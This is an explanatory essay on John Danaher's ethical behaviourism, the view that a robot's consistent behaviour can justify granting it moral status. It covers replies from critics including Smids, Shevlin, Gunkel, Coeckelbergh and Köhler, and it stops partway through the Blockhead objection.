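# Critics of John Danaher's ethical behaviourism about robots, and his replies

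## What ethical behaviourism claims

Ethical behaviourism is a view about how to tell which beings have moral status. A being has moral status when there are ethical limits, for its own sake, on how others may treat it. Nearly everyone ascribes moral status to humans, many people ascribe it to dogs and mice, and hardly anyone ascribes it to a hammer. John Danaher, the philosopher who named the view, holds that if a being consistently behaves like one that has moral status, this is enough to justify treating it as having the same status, and that no other kind of evidence overrides the behaviour. He has applied the view chiefly to robots. His critics reply that he leaves out how engineers designed and built the robot, how people relate to it, or what people would give up by recognising its status.

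Danaher was a senior lecturer in law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, when he gave the conference talk *Robots and Moral Revolutions*. He first sketched ethical behaviourism in a blog post, *Ethical Behaviourism in the Age of the Robot* (2017), and then defended it at length in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, a journal article published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. He does not regard the idea as new, since other philosophers had hinted at it, but he believes he was the first to name it and give it an extended defence.

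### The Sophia dispute and the argument

Danaher opens the article with the dispute over Saudi Arabia's decision to grant citizenship to Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot, at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017. Sophia has a humanlike face that can smile, smirk and raise its eyebrows, but its conversation and movement were more limited, and many people saw the grant as a marketing stunt. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist, called it insulting because the Saudi government does not recognise the full rights of many people, including women and migrant workers. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, naming it Isobel and teaching it to walk, and asked whether the technology press would cover that too.

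Porter's joke is the one Danaher wants to answer. Behind it he finds the thought that a machine cannot acquire moral status just by looking and acting human, and that it would also need some inner mental life. Danaher disagrees, though he does not say that Sophia has moral status, or that a robot with moral status would be entitled to citizenship. His concern is with people's ethical duties to robots and not with robots' legal rights. The argument runs as follows:

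1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such beings.
3. Therefore it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

"Rough performative equivalence" means that the robot consistently behaves like the other being (the comparator) in the respects that matter for moral status. The match need only be rough, because humans differ in their habits, careers and beliefs without losing moral status. A robot that never fidgets or scratches its nose could still pass the test. Moral status is "significant" when it strictly limits how others may treat the being, so that nobody may harm it without an overriding moral justification.

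Most of the controversy concerns the first premise, which Danaher supports with what he calls the comparative principle. Suppose that a robot behaves in roughly the same ways as a dog, and that these patterns of behaviour are what justify people in thinking they have duties to the dog. To be consistent, they must then either ascribe the same rights and duties to the robot or reconsider whether those patterns justify their duties to the dog. They cannot count a yelp as evidence of pain in the dog but not in the robot. In the 2017 post, Danaher required the robot to show all the relevant patterns. The article requires only rough equivalence, which is easier to meet.

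Under option (b), a sceptic could decide that yelping was never good evidence of pain, even in dogs. Danaher replies that the sceptic still needs some evidence that dogs feel pain, that this evidence will turn out to be other behaviours, and that a robot might show those too. This reply works only if behaviour is the only evidence available. Someone who thinks that people ascribe pain to dogs because of their behaviour *together with* a nervous system like ours can accept the comparative principle and deny that the robot meets its conditions. The principle requires people to be consistent, but Danaher needs a further argument to show that they should base their comparisons on behaviour.

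### A claim about evidence

In *What Matters for Moral Status*, a later reply to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, Danaher separates three issues that debates about moral status often conflate: which property gives a being its moral status, what evidence shows that a being has this property, and how to get from the evidence to the conclusion. Ethical behaviourism is mainly a view about evidence. An ethical behaviourist can believe that moral status comes from sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. The behaviourist adds only that behaviour is good enough evidence of sentience.

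Ethical behaviourism is easily confused with two older doctrines. The psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner thought it unscientific to explain what humans and animals do by unobservable mental states, so they adopted a rule of method that psychology should study only measurable behaviour. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle went further and treated talk about the mind as shorthand for talk about behaviour, so that "I believe it will rain" would mean roughly that the speaker will say so if asked, will take an umbrella, and so on. Danaher applies the rule of method to ethics but rejects Ryle's theory. In the 2017 post he calls that theory implausible and affirms that conscious experience is real. His view most closely resembles the Turing test, in which a judge decides whether a machine is intelligent from its answers in conversation.

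Danaher also treats behaviour as sufficient but not necessary evidence of moral status. He allows that a person in a permanent coma might have moral status because of what they are made of, regardless of what they can do, and that a natural wonder might have a moral status that does not depend on any mind. If a being does not behave like a human or a dog, that therefore does not prove that it lacks moral status.

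Danaher's claim that no other evidence overrides behaviour is separate from, and stronger than, the claim that behaviour is sufficient evidence. Evidence that is sufficient in the everyday sense can still be overridden. A thermometer reading, for example, is enough to go on until somebody finds that the thermometer is broken. On Danaher's view, only more behaviour can show that the first behaviour was misleading.

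In the article, Danaher described his argument as "strictly agnostic" about what grounds moral status. The philosopher Jilles Smids objected that pain behaviour is evidence of moral status only for someone who already thinks that sentience matters. Danaher agreed, and in *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021) he claims only to be "relatively agnostic", meaning that the test should work whichever *mental* property grounds moral status. This is a small concession, since the best-known theories all name a mental property, but it does tie ethical behaviourism to theories of that kind.

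### Why behaviour

Danaher restated his case in a lecture at Tilburg University in September 2019 and posted the text on his site as *Assessing the Moral Status of Robots* (2019). He said it put key arguments from the article in "a snappier and clearer form". The lecture's argument has three premises. The first is that the most popular criteria for moral status, such as sentience, consciousness, agency and personhood, depend on mental states or capacities. The second is that behaviour is the best evidence of those states, and often the only practicable evidence. The third is that no rival criterion defeats the behavioural evidence. In the article, the formal argument starts from the comparison between robots and other beings, and the reasons for trusting that comparison appear in the surrounding discussion. The lecture includes those reasons in the premises, so a critic can see which premise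 to deny.

The premise about evidence rests on the observation that nobody has direct access to another mind. Danaher compares this with Immanuel Kant's doctrine that people know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. Whatever gives a being moral status, people have to infer it from what they can observe. A moral rule that required them to look past every observable sign to the mind itself would be useless, because nobody could follow it.

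Danaher defines "behaviour" broadly, as every pattern an observer can detect from outside, including brain activity. He does not think brain scans give more direct access to the mind, because a scanner records brain activity and does not record a pain or a belief. Neuroscientists learn that a certain pattern of activity goes with pleasure by asking the person in the scanner what they are feeling. After the lecture, he said that the inference runs from brain state to behaviour to mental state. When an audience member objected that criminal courts use forensic evidence to establish what a defendant was thinking, Danaher answered that the evidence shows what the defendant did, and that the court infers the state of mind from that.

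This argument is persuasive about where knowledge of other minds comes from, but it does not show that outward behaviour must override brain evidence whenever the two conflict. Once researchers have matched a pattern of brain activity to pain in many people, they might reasonably trust the scan over the behaviour of someone who is pretending. Danaher grants something close to this for brain-based lie detection, where repeated checks against behaviour can give testers the confidence to infer mental states directly from brain activity. So he needs a separate argument for his premise that nothing defeats behavioural evidence. And if brain activity counts as behaviour, as his broad definition allows, a critic may ask that a robot match that too. Danaher is willing to add it to the test, but he doubts that it makes a critical moral difference.

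The hardest case for a test based on behaviour is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts like a human but has no conscious experience. Danaher supposes, for the sake of argument, that nothing can have moral status without conscious experience, and asks how people should treat a zombie. He answers that they should treat it like any other human being, because they cannot detect the difference and nobody has a duty to act on a distinction that nobody can draw ("ought implies can"). When a reviewer of the article asked about a *confirmed* zombie, Danaher replied that nobody could confirm that something was a zombie, because no one could have evidence strong enough to undermine the evidence of its behaviour.

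That reply seems right for zombies as philosophers usually describe them. Such a zombie is a physical duplicate of a human, so a surgeon or a brain scanner would find nothing unusual, and the confirming evidence could not exist. But anyone can open up a robot and find circuits and code where a dog has nerves. Danaher and his critics disagree about whether that discovery should count against the evidence of the robot's behaviour, so answering that nothing could count against it assumes his conclusion.

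In a note to the zombie case, Danaher goes beyond a claim about evidence. Some philosophers think that a being could be sentient without giving any outward sign of it. He would reject this as an account of moral status, because he thinks sentience must be knowable to ground moral status. But a pain that no one could detect would still hurt the being that had it. If no one could detect the pain, it follows only that people could not be blamed for missing it.

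### A robot dog with an injured leg

Danaher's example of a comparator is an animal that yelps when hurt and recoils from things that cause pain. People believe they have duties to real dogs because dogs can feel pain, and they believe this because of how dogs behave. If a robot dog with a damaged leg yelps when someone twists the leg, and backs away from a heater that scorched it the day before, then by the comparative principle this behaviour begins to count in favour of people having duties to the robot too.

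A single performance may mislead, so it is only initial evidence. To illustrate how people detect faking, Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office, whimpering about a sore leg. You suspect a lie. The next day you see the friend running up and down the street and jumping on the spot a hundred times, and you learn that nobody else has heard about the leg. You then have good reason to disbelieve the complaint. If the friend had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have had no such reason. In both cases you settle the matter from further behaviour, without inspecting the pain itself.

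An examiner could watch the robot in the same way for some days, in different places, with and without an audience. If it yelps at its owner's touch but runs on the damaged leg an hour later, the yelp was poor evidence of pain. If it keeps its weight off the leg all week, shields it from strangers and learns to avoid the stairs, then on Danaher's view people are justified in believing that it is in pain. Pointing to the lines of code that produce the yelp would not by itself remove that justification.

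People would then probably owe the robot what they owe a dog. Danaher suggests they would have duties not to damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without an overriding moral justification. They would not owe it what they owe an adult human, since moral standing doesn't bring every human right. In the lecture, he remarks that a goat could have moral standing without a right to own property.

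### Replaceable bodies and accumulated differences

In the article, Danaher anticipates seven objections: robots are made of the wrong material; they have the wrong origin; they exist to serve their owners; their behaviour is a deception; moral status arises from relations rather than properties; beings with replaceable bodies and copied memories are too strange to have moral status; and many small differences add up to a decisive one.

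According to the objection from strangeness, a robot does not need the same moral respect as a dog because it is much harder to destroy permanently. Its owner can replace a broken leg and restore its memories from a backup after a "fatal" error. Danaher replies that beings with equal moral status may need different protections, as two humans may. He adds that surgeons increasingly replace parts of human bodies too. Cochlear implants do not make it acceptable to deafen someone. If replaceability did weaken a being's claim to protection, it would do so for humans as much as for robots.

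The implant example deals well with replaceable limbs, and a spare leg would not relieve the pain of losing the first one. The example does not cover copied memories, because no human has a backup. For those, Danaher has to rely on his point that protections may vary, which fits poorly with the comparative principle that people must ascribe "the same rights and duties" to the robot. The better reading is that the robot gets the same *status*, and that people then work out its protections from what would actually harm it. Destroying a robot with a recent backup might be a lesser wrong than killing a dog because it does less harm, but this would not lower the robot's moral status.

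The last objection is that a robot differs from a dog in its material, origin and purpose, and these differences may be decisive together even if none is decisive alone. Danaher finds it mysterious how morally irrelevant differences could become relevant when combined, and says the objector must explain it. He is right if each difference is irrelevant. But ethical behaviourism is a claim about evidence, and differences that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence.

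Danaher considers a version in which each difference has a little weight. He replies that behavioural equivalence would "swamp everything else", and that if a robot's conduct matched a human's in all the ways that count, refusing it moral status would be "unduly reckless and insensitive". But recklessness concerns how bad a mistake would be. It is a reason to be careful with the robot, and does not make the robot more likely to be sentient. The reply therefore succeeds only if Danaher can show that material, origin and purpose each carry almost no weight as evidence.

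## Evidence from a robot's design, material and cognitive architecture

### Material, origin and purpose

To test whether material matters, Danaher imagines someone who learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with an entirely silicon-based biology. The spouse is as loving and supportive as ever, and Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to withdraw the spouse's moral status because of this discovery. In a gradual version, artificial parts that do the same work replace a human spouse's organs one by one, and Danaher sees no stage at which the spouse should lose moral status.

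These cases count strongly against the view that only biological beings can have moral status, but less against the view that biology is evidence of moral status. After the doctors' report, the human partner can no longer cite a shared kind of body as a reason for thinking that the spouse has feelings, but keeps the other reasons gathered over twenty years. Even if the alien had copied human manners to pass as human, it would have needed a mind of its own to keep up the disguise, whereas a robot that copies human manners may depend entirely on its engineers' thinking.

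The philosopher Michael Hauskeller raised that worry in 2017, when he asked whether a robot could be a real lover. He argued that if a robot behaves lovingly because engineers programmed it to, people can explain its behaviour without supposing that it loves anyone, so they have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher replies that humans and animals can also be designed, through selective breeding and perhaps soon genetic engineering, and that a genetically enhanced baby would deserve the same moral status as any other. Some engineers already develop machines by imitating mutation and selection, and he finds it implausible that these machines should have a moral status that other machines lack. He also appeals, more tentatively, to emerging norms about transgender people, which he reads as giving more weight to how people consistently present themselves than to their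 biological origins.

He treats purpose similarly. Natural selection shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and many theists believe that God made them to worship him, but having such a purpose does not lower anyone's moral status. Being owned does not lower it either. People once owned other people, and recognising the moral status of the enslaved was a reason to end the ownership.

Hauskeller's objection was about how behaviour is explained, not about whether a designed being can have moral status, which is the question these replies address. He left open that robots might one day be real persons. A programmer who writes a routine for yelping supplies a new explanation of the yelp, whereas genetic engineers who alter an embryo supply no new explanation of the baby's cries, because they do not write the cries, which come from a nervous system much like any other baby's.

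### Smids on the best explanation

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, turns Hauskeller's point into a general critique. He first examines how Danaher infers moral status from behaviour. Danaher argues by analogy that if a robot is like an animal in all important respects, people should treat the two alike. Smids objects that an analogy supports its conclusion only moderately, whereas Danaher wants people to be as confident about the robot's moral status as they are about the animal's.

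An analogy also needs something to compare the robot with. Smids imagines a robot that has the same processing capacities as a robot dog but is designed to mix the behaviour of several species. It finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and responds to a kind word by wagging its tail like a dog and then spinning like a cat. No animal is a plausible comparison for it, yet if the robot dog is sentient, this robot should be too. People already believe that hamsters, lions and dogs feel pain, despite their very different behaviour, because pain best explains what each does when hurt. Smids concludes that ethical behaviourism is strongest as an inference to the best explanation, in which people accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence.

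Smids rejects Danaher's claim to be neutral about the ground of moral status. A yelp is explained by pain, not by moral status itself, so anyone who judges moral status from behaviour needs a view about which mental property to look for. Danaher himself relies on such a view when he says that a robot need not sweat or fidget to pass his test, because without one he could not say why sweating matters less than screaming.

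Smids then asks why only behaviour should count as evidence, if the aim is to find the best explanation. Suppose that a robot dog matches a real dog's behaviour but is still recognisable as a robot, and that it screams and runs away when someone kicks it. It might feel pain, or its makers might have designed it to simulate pain behaviour. Smids thinks the second explanation is far better. He argues that nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and that a designer who did know would have little reason to build one, because the pain would complicate the machine without improving its outward performance.

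The table uses illustrative probabilities to show why the design matters. Each row starts with a probability that the being is sentient, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability after someone observes the behaviour. In the first row, the result is (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.95.

| Case | Chance of the behaviour if sentient | Chance of the behaviour if not sentient | Probability of sentience before | Probability of sentience after |
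|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain behaviour that nobody designed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Pain behaviour in a machine built to mimic it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same machine does something its makers did not plan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Pain behaviour that nobody designed, in a being without nerves | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the yelp is no evidence of pain, because the machine would yelp whether or not it felt any. Watching it for longer would not help if the makers had also planned for the limp, the flinch and the avoidance of stairs. This is a serious problem for Danaher's consistency check. The check can expose a friend who is faking a sore leg, because fakers tend to slip up, but careful engineering could stop a machine from slipping up.

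But the second row does not show that the machine lacks feelings, since the probability is unchanged. Smids goes further, saying that the design makes it nearly certain that the robot dog is not sentient. That claim depends on his other premise, that nobody could have built pain into it or would have wanted to. The premise is plausible for a robot whose makers wrote each response by hand. It is weaker for one that learned its behaviour, and Danaher points out that machine learning may produce robots with no clearly interpretable purpose. If engineers reward a robot only for crossing a room and it starts to guard a damaged leg, it is no longer a good explanation to say that they designed it to limp. The third row represents a case of this kind, in which behaviour again provides some evidence of feelings.

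Smids also considers the reply that nobody could build a machine that behaved exactly as if it were self-aware without making it self-aware. He allows that this may be true, but he doubts it because people respond so readily to social cues. He thinks a robot would only have to show the cues that lead people to ascribe beliefs and emotions to it. This seems too quick, because a robot that convinces a visitor by making eye contact can still fail when a sceptic studies it for a month, and Danaher's test requires it to pass that kind of scrutiny.

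### Nerves and ancestry

Smids's last point is that a robot's material is evidence of what it can feel, though he does not claim that moral status requires a biological body. A dog has nerves and a central nervous system, and its shared evolutionary ancestry with humans gave the two species similar brains. People know that such brains can produce pain but do not know whether silicon can, although Smids accepts that it might. In the table, the robot's lack of nerves lowers the starting probability, so even informative behaviour leaves more doubt about the robot than about the dog.

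Smids gives the example of Kevin Warwick, who grew neurons from a rat foetus in a dish and connected the living network to a robot. Warwick speculated that a similar network might become conscious if it had as many neurons as a human brain, about 100 billion, in a three-dimensional structure. He based this on the network's biological similarity to a brain, not on the robot's behaviour. Smids thinks this is a reasonable way to argue, whether or not the speculation is right.

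He grants that ethical behaviourism works for humans. Once people have seen enough behaviour to be sure that they are dealing with a fellow human, the question of moral status is settled. Behaviour can seem sufficient by itself partly because everyone we meet in everyday life has roughly the same kind of body, so nobody has to mention it. DeGrazia's *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status* similarly describes knowledge of other people's minds as an inference to the best explanation of their behaviour, against a background of shared species and similar neuroanatomy. Robots are unusual because they can behave in familiar ways without sharing that background.

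Smids also disputes Danaher's claim that ethical behaviourism matches daily practice. Many people treat Aibo, a robot dog, and Paro, a robot seal, as if they had feelings. But when the psychologist Sherry Turkle and her colleagues asked people directly, most knew they were projecting emotions that the robots did not really have, which means they were already using what they knew about the robots' inner workings.

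One way to use all this evidence is to stop looking for a single decisive test. Mosakas (2024) argues in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?* that people can justifiably hold varying degrees of belief about whether a being has a mind, and that both its internal structure and its outward behaviour must count. This approach gives up the clear verdicts Danaher wanted from his test, but it can accommodate cases like those in the last two rows of the table.

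### Danaher's reply to Smids and Nyholm

Danaher answered both Smids and Sven Nyholm, another philosopher of robotics, in his reply to Shevlin. Nyholm had objected, mainly when discussing friendship between humans and robots, that what ultimately matters is what a being can feel inside, however it behaves. Danaher says that both critics confuse the ground of moral status with the evidence for it, and that an ethical behaviourist can agree with Nyholm about the ground.

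This reply succeeds against Nyholm, at least as Danaher reports him, but not against Smids, who draws the same distinction and says explicitly that a robot's material matters as evidence of its mental properties.

Danaher makes some concessions about the form of the inference. He says that ethical behaviourism is a general theory about evidence, which people can use to build an argument from analogy or an inference to the best explanation. He recommends comparing a contested being with several others, which partly addresses Smids's mixed animal, since an examiner could compare its roar with a lion's and its tail-wagging with a dog's. He also moves from strict to relative neutrality about the ground of moral status. More boldly, he suggests that sufficiently varied and consistent behaviour might convince even someone who cannot say which mental property matters.

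Danaher does not deny that people use other kinds of evidence, but he says it is less reliable than behaviour and so does not defeat the behavioural evidence. He refers readers to his earlier work for the details, but that work argues that a designed being can have moral status, which Smids accepts. The appeal to reliability also doesn't answer Smids's point about design. Knowledge of a robot's design shows whether its behaviour is good evidence of pain, rather than providing a separate and less reliable measure of pain. Similarly, discovering that a thermometer is broken gives people a reason to distrust its reading without giving them a second measurement of the temperature.

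In 2022 Danaher acknowledged that he had not addressed all of Smids's criticisms. He thought that Smids had misconstrued his main claims but had found at least one crucial ambiguity in the original article. The most important argument he left unanswered is that design can explain the robot's behaviour better than pain does. To answer it, Danaher needs to show either that engineers could not produce such thorough mimicry without producing a mind, or that knowing about the mimicry should make no difference. He asserts something close to the latter, but his examples do not establish it.

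### Shevlin's cognitive equivalence

Shevlin is more sympathetic to Danaher than Smids is. In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin (2021) surveys five possible tests: people's intuitions, intelligence, desires and autonomous behaviour, evidence of sentience, and behavioural equivalence. He finds behavioural equivalence the most promising, but his own version, cognitive equivalence, requires a match in cognitive mechanisms rather than behaviour. An artificial system counts as a moral patient to the extent that it shares these mechanisms with beings, such as animals, that people already accept as moral patients. His examples include working memory, memory of particular past events, and an internal system that registers events as desirable or undesirable.

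Danaher finds three objections to his own view in Shevlin's paper. One is that a test based on comparison cannot assess beings that behave like no human or animal. Danaher replies that this is a fault only if there is good evidence of another kind that these beings have moral status, and whether such evidence exists is the point in dispute. His reply is fair, because the objection has little force unless someone first shows that non-behavioural evidence is any good.

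A more practical worry is that engineers can game the test. Once people publish a list of behaviours that count as signs of moral status, an engineer can build a machine that performs them and does little else. Danaher replies that people can game every test of a hidden mental state. Suspects can beat a traditional lie detector by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles, and brain scans by controlling their attention. He says the best examiners can do is use varied criteria and keep updating them.

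Danaher is right that any test can be gamed, but some are harder to game than others. An engineer can make a robot whimper with a loudspeaker and a few lines of code. To pass Shevlin's test as well, the engineer would have to build a memory, a system of values and the connections between them, and it would then be much less clear that the robot's behaviour was faked. Danaher's advice to use varied criteria is also a reason to include criteria about the robot's internal workings.

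The objection Danaher considers most important involves an imaginary deep-sea slug that reacts to injury much as a more complex animal would, but through mechanisms in its skin, without a central nervous system. Shevlin thinks the lack of a central nervous system should defeat the slug's claim to moral status. He also discusses animals that keep behaving in sophisticated ways after losing their heads or the upper parts of their brains, and cites an experiment in which chickens without a functioning cerebrum still showed pain-related behaviour.

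Danaher accepts that most people would hesitate over the slug but denies that they are justified unless they already assume that architecture matters. He compares the slug with people who have congenital hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the brain. Some of them lack structures that most human brains have and yet behave fairly normally, and nobody should doubt their moral status for that reason. The example shows that people should not insist on a standard anatomy. But Shevlin's test is about cognitive mechanisms, which the slug he describes lacks. Someone with hydrocephalus who remembers last week and plans for tomorrow has those mechanisms, wherever in the brain they sit.

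Danaher's deeper reply extends his point about brain scans to cognitive architecture. Researchers learned what brain regions do by observing that people with damage to one region stopped forming long-term memories, while people with damage to another became irritable and impulsive. Psychologists still test memory by setting tasks. He concludes, "It's behaviour all the way down". The history is right, but as with the scans, researchers can still use a map they drew from behaviour to correct their interpretation of new behaviour, including the slug's.

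He also admits that his position is circular. People need behaviour to infer what is going on in a mind, but they need assumptions about the mind to interpret the behaviour. He suspects that the process began with each person associating their own experience with their own behaviour, though he adds that people cannot use their own experience as evidence about the moral status of others. If it did begin there, there is less reason to privilege behaviour over other evidence. A person who burns a hand finds that pain accompanies having skin and nerves as well as crying out, and nothing in that first case shows that they should generalise from the cry.

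Danaher and Shevlin may differ little in practice, as both recognise. In a note, Shevlin suggests that Danaher might accept cognitive explanations so long as he could restate them as predictions about behaviour. Shevlin adds that most of the theoretical vocabulary of cognitive science can be restated this way, at least in principle, so "behaviourism" would then be a misleading name for Danaher's view.

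### BabyX and language models

Real systems also challenge Danaher's view. The company Soul Machines built BabyX, an on-screen simulation of an 18-month-old baby that responds to a user's face and voice, learns words, and smiles, laughs and cries. A simplified model of the mammalian brain drives its behaviour. Basic emotional circuits change the levels of eight simulated brain and body chemicals, which affect the rest of the system. Simulated cortisol, for example, raises the heart and breathing rates. BabyX also stores past events, links them with emotions and uses them to predict what will happen next.

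BabyX's developers compare it with a simpler agent of their own, an animated adult that follows rules people write in advance, such as "if the user is angry, look worried". This scripted agent has no goals and learns nothing from its interactions. The developers report that the two are about equally convincing, and that some users worry they have hurt the scripted agent's feelings. The developers conclude that the scripted agent clearly isn't a moral patient. They don't think BabyX is one yet either, but they expect that a more complete brain model might one day put it on a level with a rat or a mouse, and they propose an ethics committee to review its status.

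This comparison improves on Smids's argument in one respect. Engineers designed both agents to simulate emotion, so that fact cannot distinguish them, but the way each produces its behaviour can. Danaher could fairly answer that a longer test would distinguish them by behaviour alone, because BabyX can learn to associate a particular event with distress and an agent that cannot learn never will. But the developers knew to look for that difference because they had read the code. Their ranking also depends on contested theories of emotion, which tie feeling to evolutionarily old circuits deep in the brain, and on their own judgement that the two agents are equally convincing.

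Language models raise the problem of mimicry on a much larger scale. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, observes that many people now struggle to tell a model from a human in short conversations, so the models come close to rough performative equivalence, at least in conversation. He credits Eric Schwitzgebel and Pober with the point that this behaviour derives causally from human behaviour. Developers train the models on human writing, which is full of people describing their fears, pains and pleasures. A model that has learned to continue such writing will produce the sentence "I feel anxious" whether or not it feels anything, so the sentence by itself is very weak evidence of sentience, as in the second row of the table. It is not evidence against sentience either, and Shevlin considers the science of consciousness too divided to settle the matter. He compares the models with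 an imaginary alien species that has its own art, science and friendships, but whose brains could not support consciousness according to the best current theories. The aliens' behaviour would be a reason to doubt those theories, because they did not learn it from humans. A language model would provide a similar reason only if it did something that its training on human text and its developers' later adjustments did not explain.

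## Relations with people as the basis of moral status

### Taking on a face

Smids and Shevlin disagree with Danaher about what counts as evidence, but all three assume that moral status depends on something about the robot itself. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject that assumption. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), they describe the usual method, which they call the properties approach, as choosing a property that is sufficient for moral status, such as sentience, and granting moral status to any being found to have it. On their relational approach, moral status arises from how people encounter a being and respond to it, and people ascribe properties to the being afterwards to justify their response.

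The idea comes from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics begins when another person's face interrupts our self-absorption and demands a response. This demand comes before we know what the other is. Levinas had humans in mind and was unsure whether an animal such as a snake could have a face. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, extend the idea to animals, and both have also applied relational thinking to robots. They ask under what conditions a particular animal *takes on* a face. They don't want people to ask whether it *has* one, because that would make the face one more property to check for.

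One such condition is having a name. Farming families often forbid children to name baby animals meant for slaughter, because it is hard to turn a named piglet into meat. Another is where the animal lives. A dog that shares the house becomes part of the household, while a pig on an industrial farm rarely meets anyone who could form a personal relationship with it. Pigs can feel pain as dogs can, so the capacity for pain does not explain why people treat the two so differently.

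This is a convincing description of how people behave, but it does not show that the behaviour is right. Someone who bases moral status on sentience will say that people are treating the pig wrongly.

### Danaher's answers to four criticisms

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel make four criticisms of the properties approach. Danaher answers each because he considers his own view similar to that approach.

The first is human bias. Peter Singer bases animals' moral claims on their capacity to suffer, and Tom Regan bases them on animals having lives that matter to them. Both start from something that matters to humans and then look for it elsewhere, so an animal counts only to the extent that it resembles us. Danaher doubts that people can start from anything other than what they know about humans. He adds that resembling a human should be enough for moral status but not required for it.

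Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also point out that nobody can observe suffering. The sound a lobster makes when a cook boils it alive may express pain or may be a reflex. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel doubt that examining the lobster's nervous system would settle the question. Danaher accepts the difficulty, thinks everyone else should too, and treats it as a reason to rely on behaviour. But the lobster is also a hard case for him, because people have observed its behaviour and still disagree about what it means.

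Their other two criticisms concern who decides which beings have moral status. The first is that leaving scientists to find out who can suffer makes the question look morally neutral, although whoever answers it also decides who belongs to the moral community. The second is that people inherit the boundaries of that community from earlier generations, and those boundaries once excluded women, children and slaves. Danaher regards both points as consistent with his view and takes them as reasons to set a lower, precautionary threshold, which would admit more beings and do less to preserve the status quo.

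A lower threshold does not fully answer the point about neutrality, since somebody must still choose which behaviours count. Danaher is in a stronger position on inherited exclusions. Enslaved people behaved like their owners in every way that matters morally, so his test would have condemned slavery at any time. He admits that people in the past may not have judged moral status by behaviour, but says they may have been wrong not to. The relational approach has more trouble with a slave owner who meets enslaved people every day and never sees them as people to whom he has moral obligations.

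### The robot nobody has named

Danaher also claims that the two approaches are compatible, since under both, people should attend to how a robot presents itself rather than worry about what it is in itself. He thinks Gunkel and Coeckelbergh only add further criteria, such as names and shared homes, which might be sufficient for moral status, at least in combination with other factors, but are not necessary. He imagines a robot that behaves just like a human but has no name, or no embodied relations with people, and he cannot see why this should make a critical difference.

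The example counts against anyone who makes having a name a requirement for moral status, since people can still wrong a shipwrecked stranger whom nobody knows. But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh treat naming only as one thing that helps a being take on a face, and anyone who finds the robot and wonders what to do with it has already encountered it. Danaher could reply that if everyone who met the robot ought to respond to it, the reason seems to be its behaviour, which is what his test examines.

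The claim of compatibility is weaker, because Danaher treats relations as extra criteria for a status that the robot has or lacks anyway, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh deny that there is any such prior fact. Both sides start from the Kantian premise that people know things only as they appear. Danaher infers from the appearances that a robot probably feels pain, while Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that people project onto the robot whatever they believe about its inner nature. Names are also poor evidence of sentience, since the name someone gives their car is evidence only about the owner. The two views may still agree about many particular robots, but for different reasons.

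Neither Gunkel nor Coeckelbergh appears to have replied directly to ethical behaviourism. Their 2025 chapter does not mention Danaher, but it answers critics such as Nyholm, who say that a being's properties still matter to how people should relate to it. They reply that they never wanted to do without properties. In their view, properties count as they appear to people within a relationship, which brings their position closer to Danaher's interest in observable behaviour.

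This does not fully meet Nyholm's objection. He had granted that people usually respond to others without first reasoning from a list of properties to moral concern, but he denied that this makes mental properties unimportant to how people *ought* to respond. A nurse may comfort a patient before forming any belief about the patient's pain, but the pain can still be the reason comforting the patient is right.

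Danaher does see one critical difference, which is that the relational approach gives no clear guidance and is not meant to. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel decline to say, for example, that farmers should treat their animals more personally. They want people to examine the language, buildings and habits that determine which animals they notice. That is useful work, but an owner deciding whether to erase a robot's memory needs an answer. Danaher's test gives one only after people agree which behaviours matter and how closely the robot must match them. He leaves both questions open, so his test has a smaller advantage than he suggests.

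### Blockhead and the Global Brain

Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that neither ethical behaviourism nor the relational approach can avoid the philosophy of mind. He reads both as "minimalist" theories, meaning that they give a sufficient condition for granting moral status without taking sides on what it takes to have a mind.

Köhler adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block to argue against Danaher. At any moment a person can distinguish only finitely many inputs, such as sights and sounds, and can respond in only finitely many ways. In principle, an engineer could therefore write a complete table of one person's responses to everything that might happen to them, store it on a chip, and let the chip control a body like that person's. This machine, the person's Blockhead twin, does what the person would do in every situation,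 but only by looking up each response in the table. Köhler asks whom you should save if a boulder is about to crush either the human or the twin. He thinks you should clearly save the human, and that the best explanation for this is that the twin has no mind.

Nobody could build such a twin. Even if only ten things could happen each second, a table covering 100 seconds would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This helps Danaher a little in practice, because a robot that passes a long and varied examination cannot be relying on a complete table. But it does not answer Köhler, who wants to know why people would deny the twin moral status if it existed.

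Danaher can reply that the twin does not behave like a human, because he counts brain activity as behaviour and nothing inside the twin works like a brain. This reply fits badly with his own doubt that brain function makes a critical moral difference. Köhler also argues that it makes Danaher's verdicts the same as those of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, would be the state that injury causes and that makes someone cry out and want it to stop.

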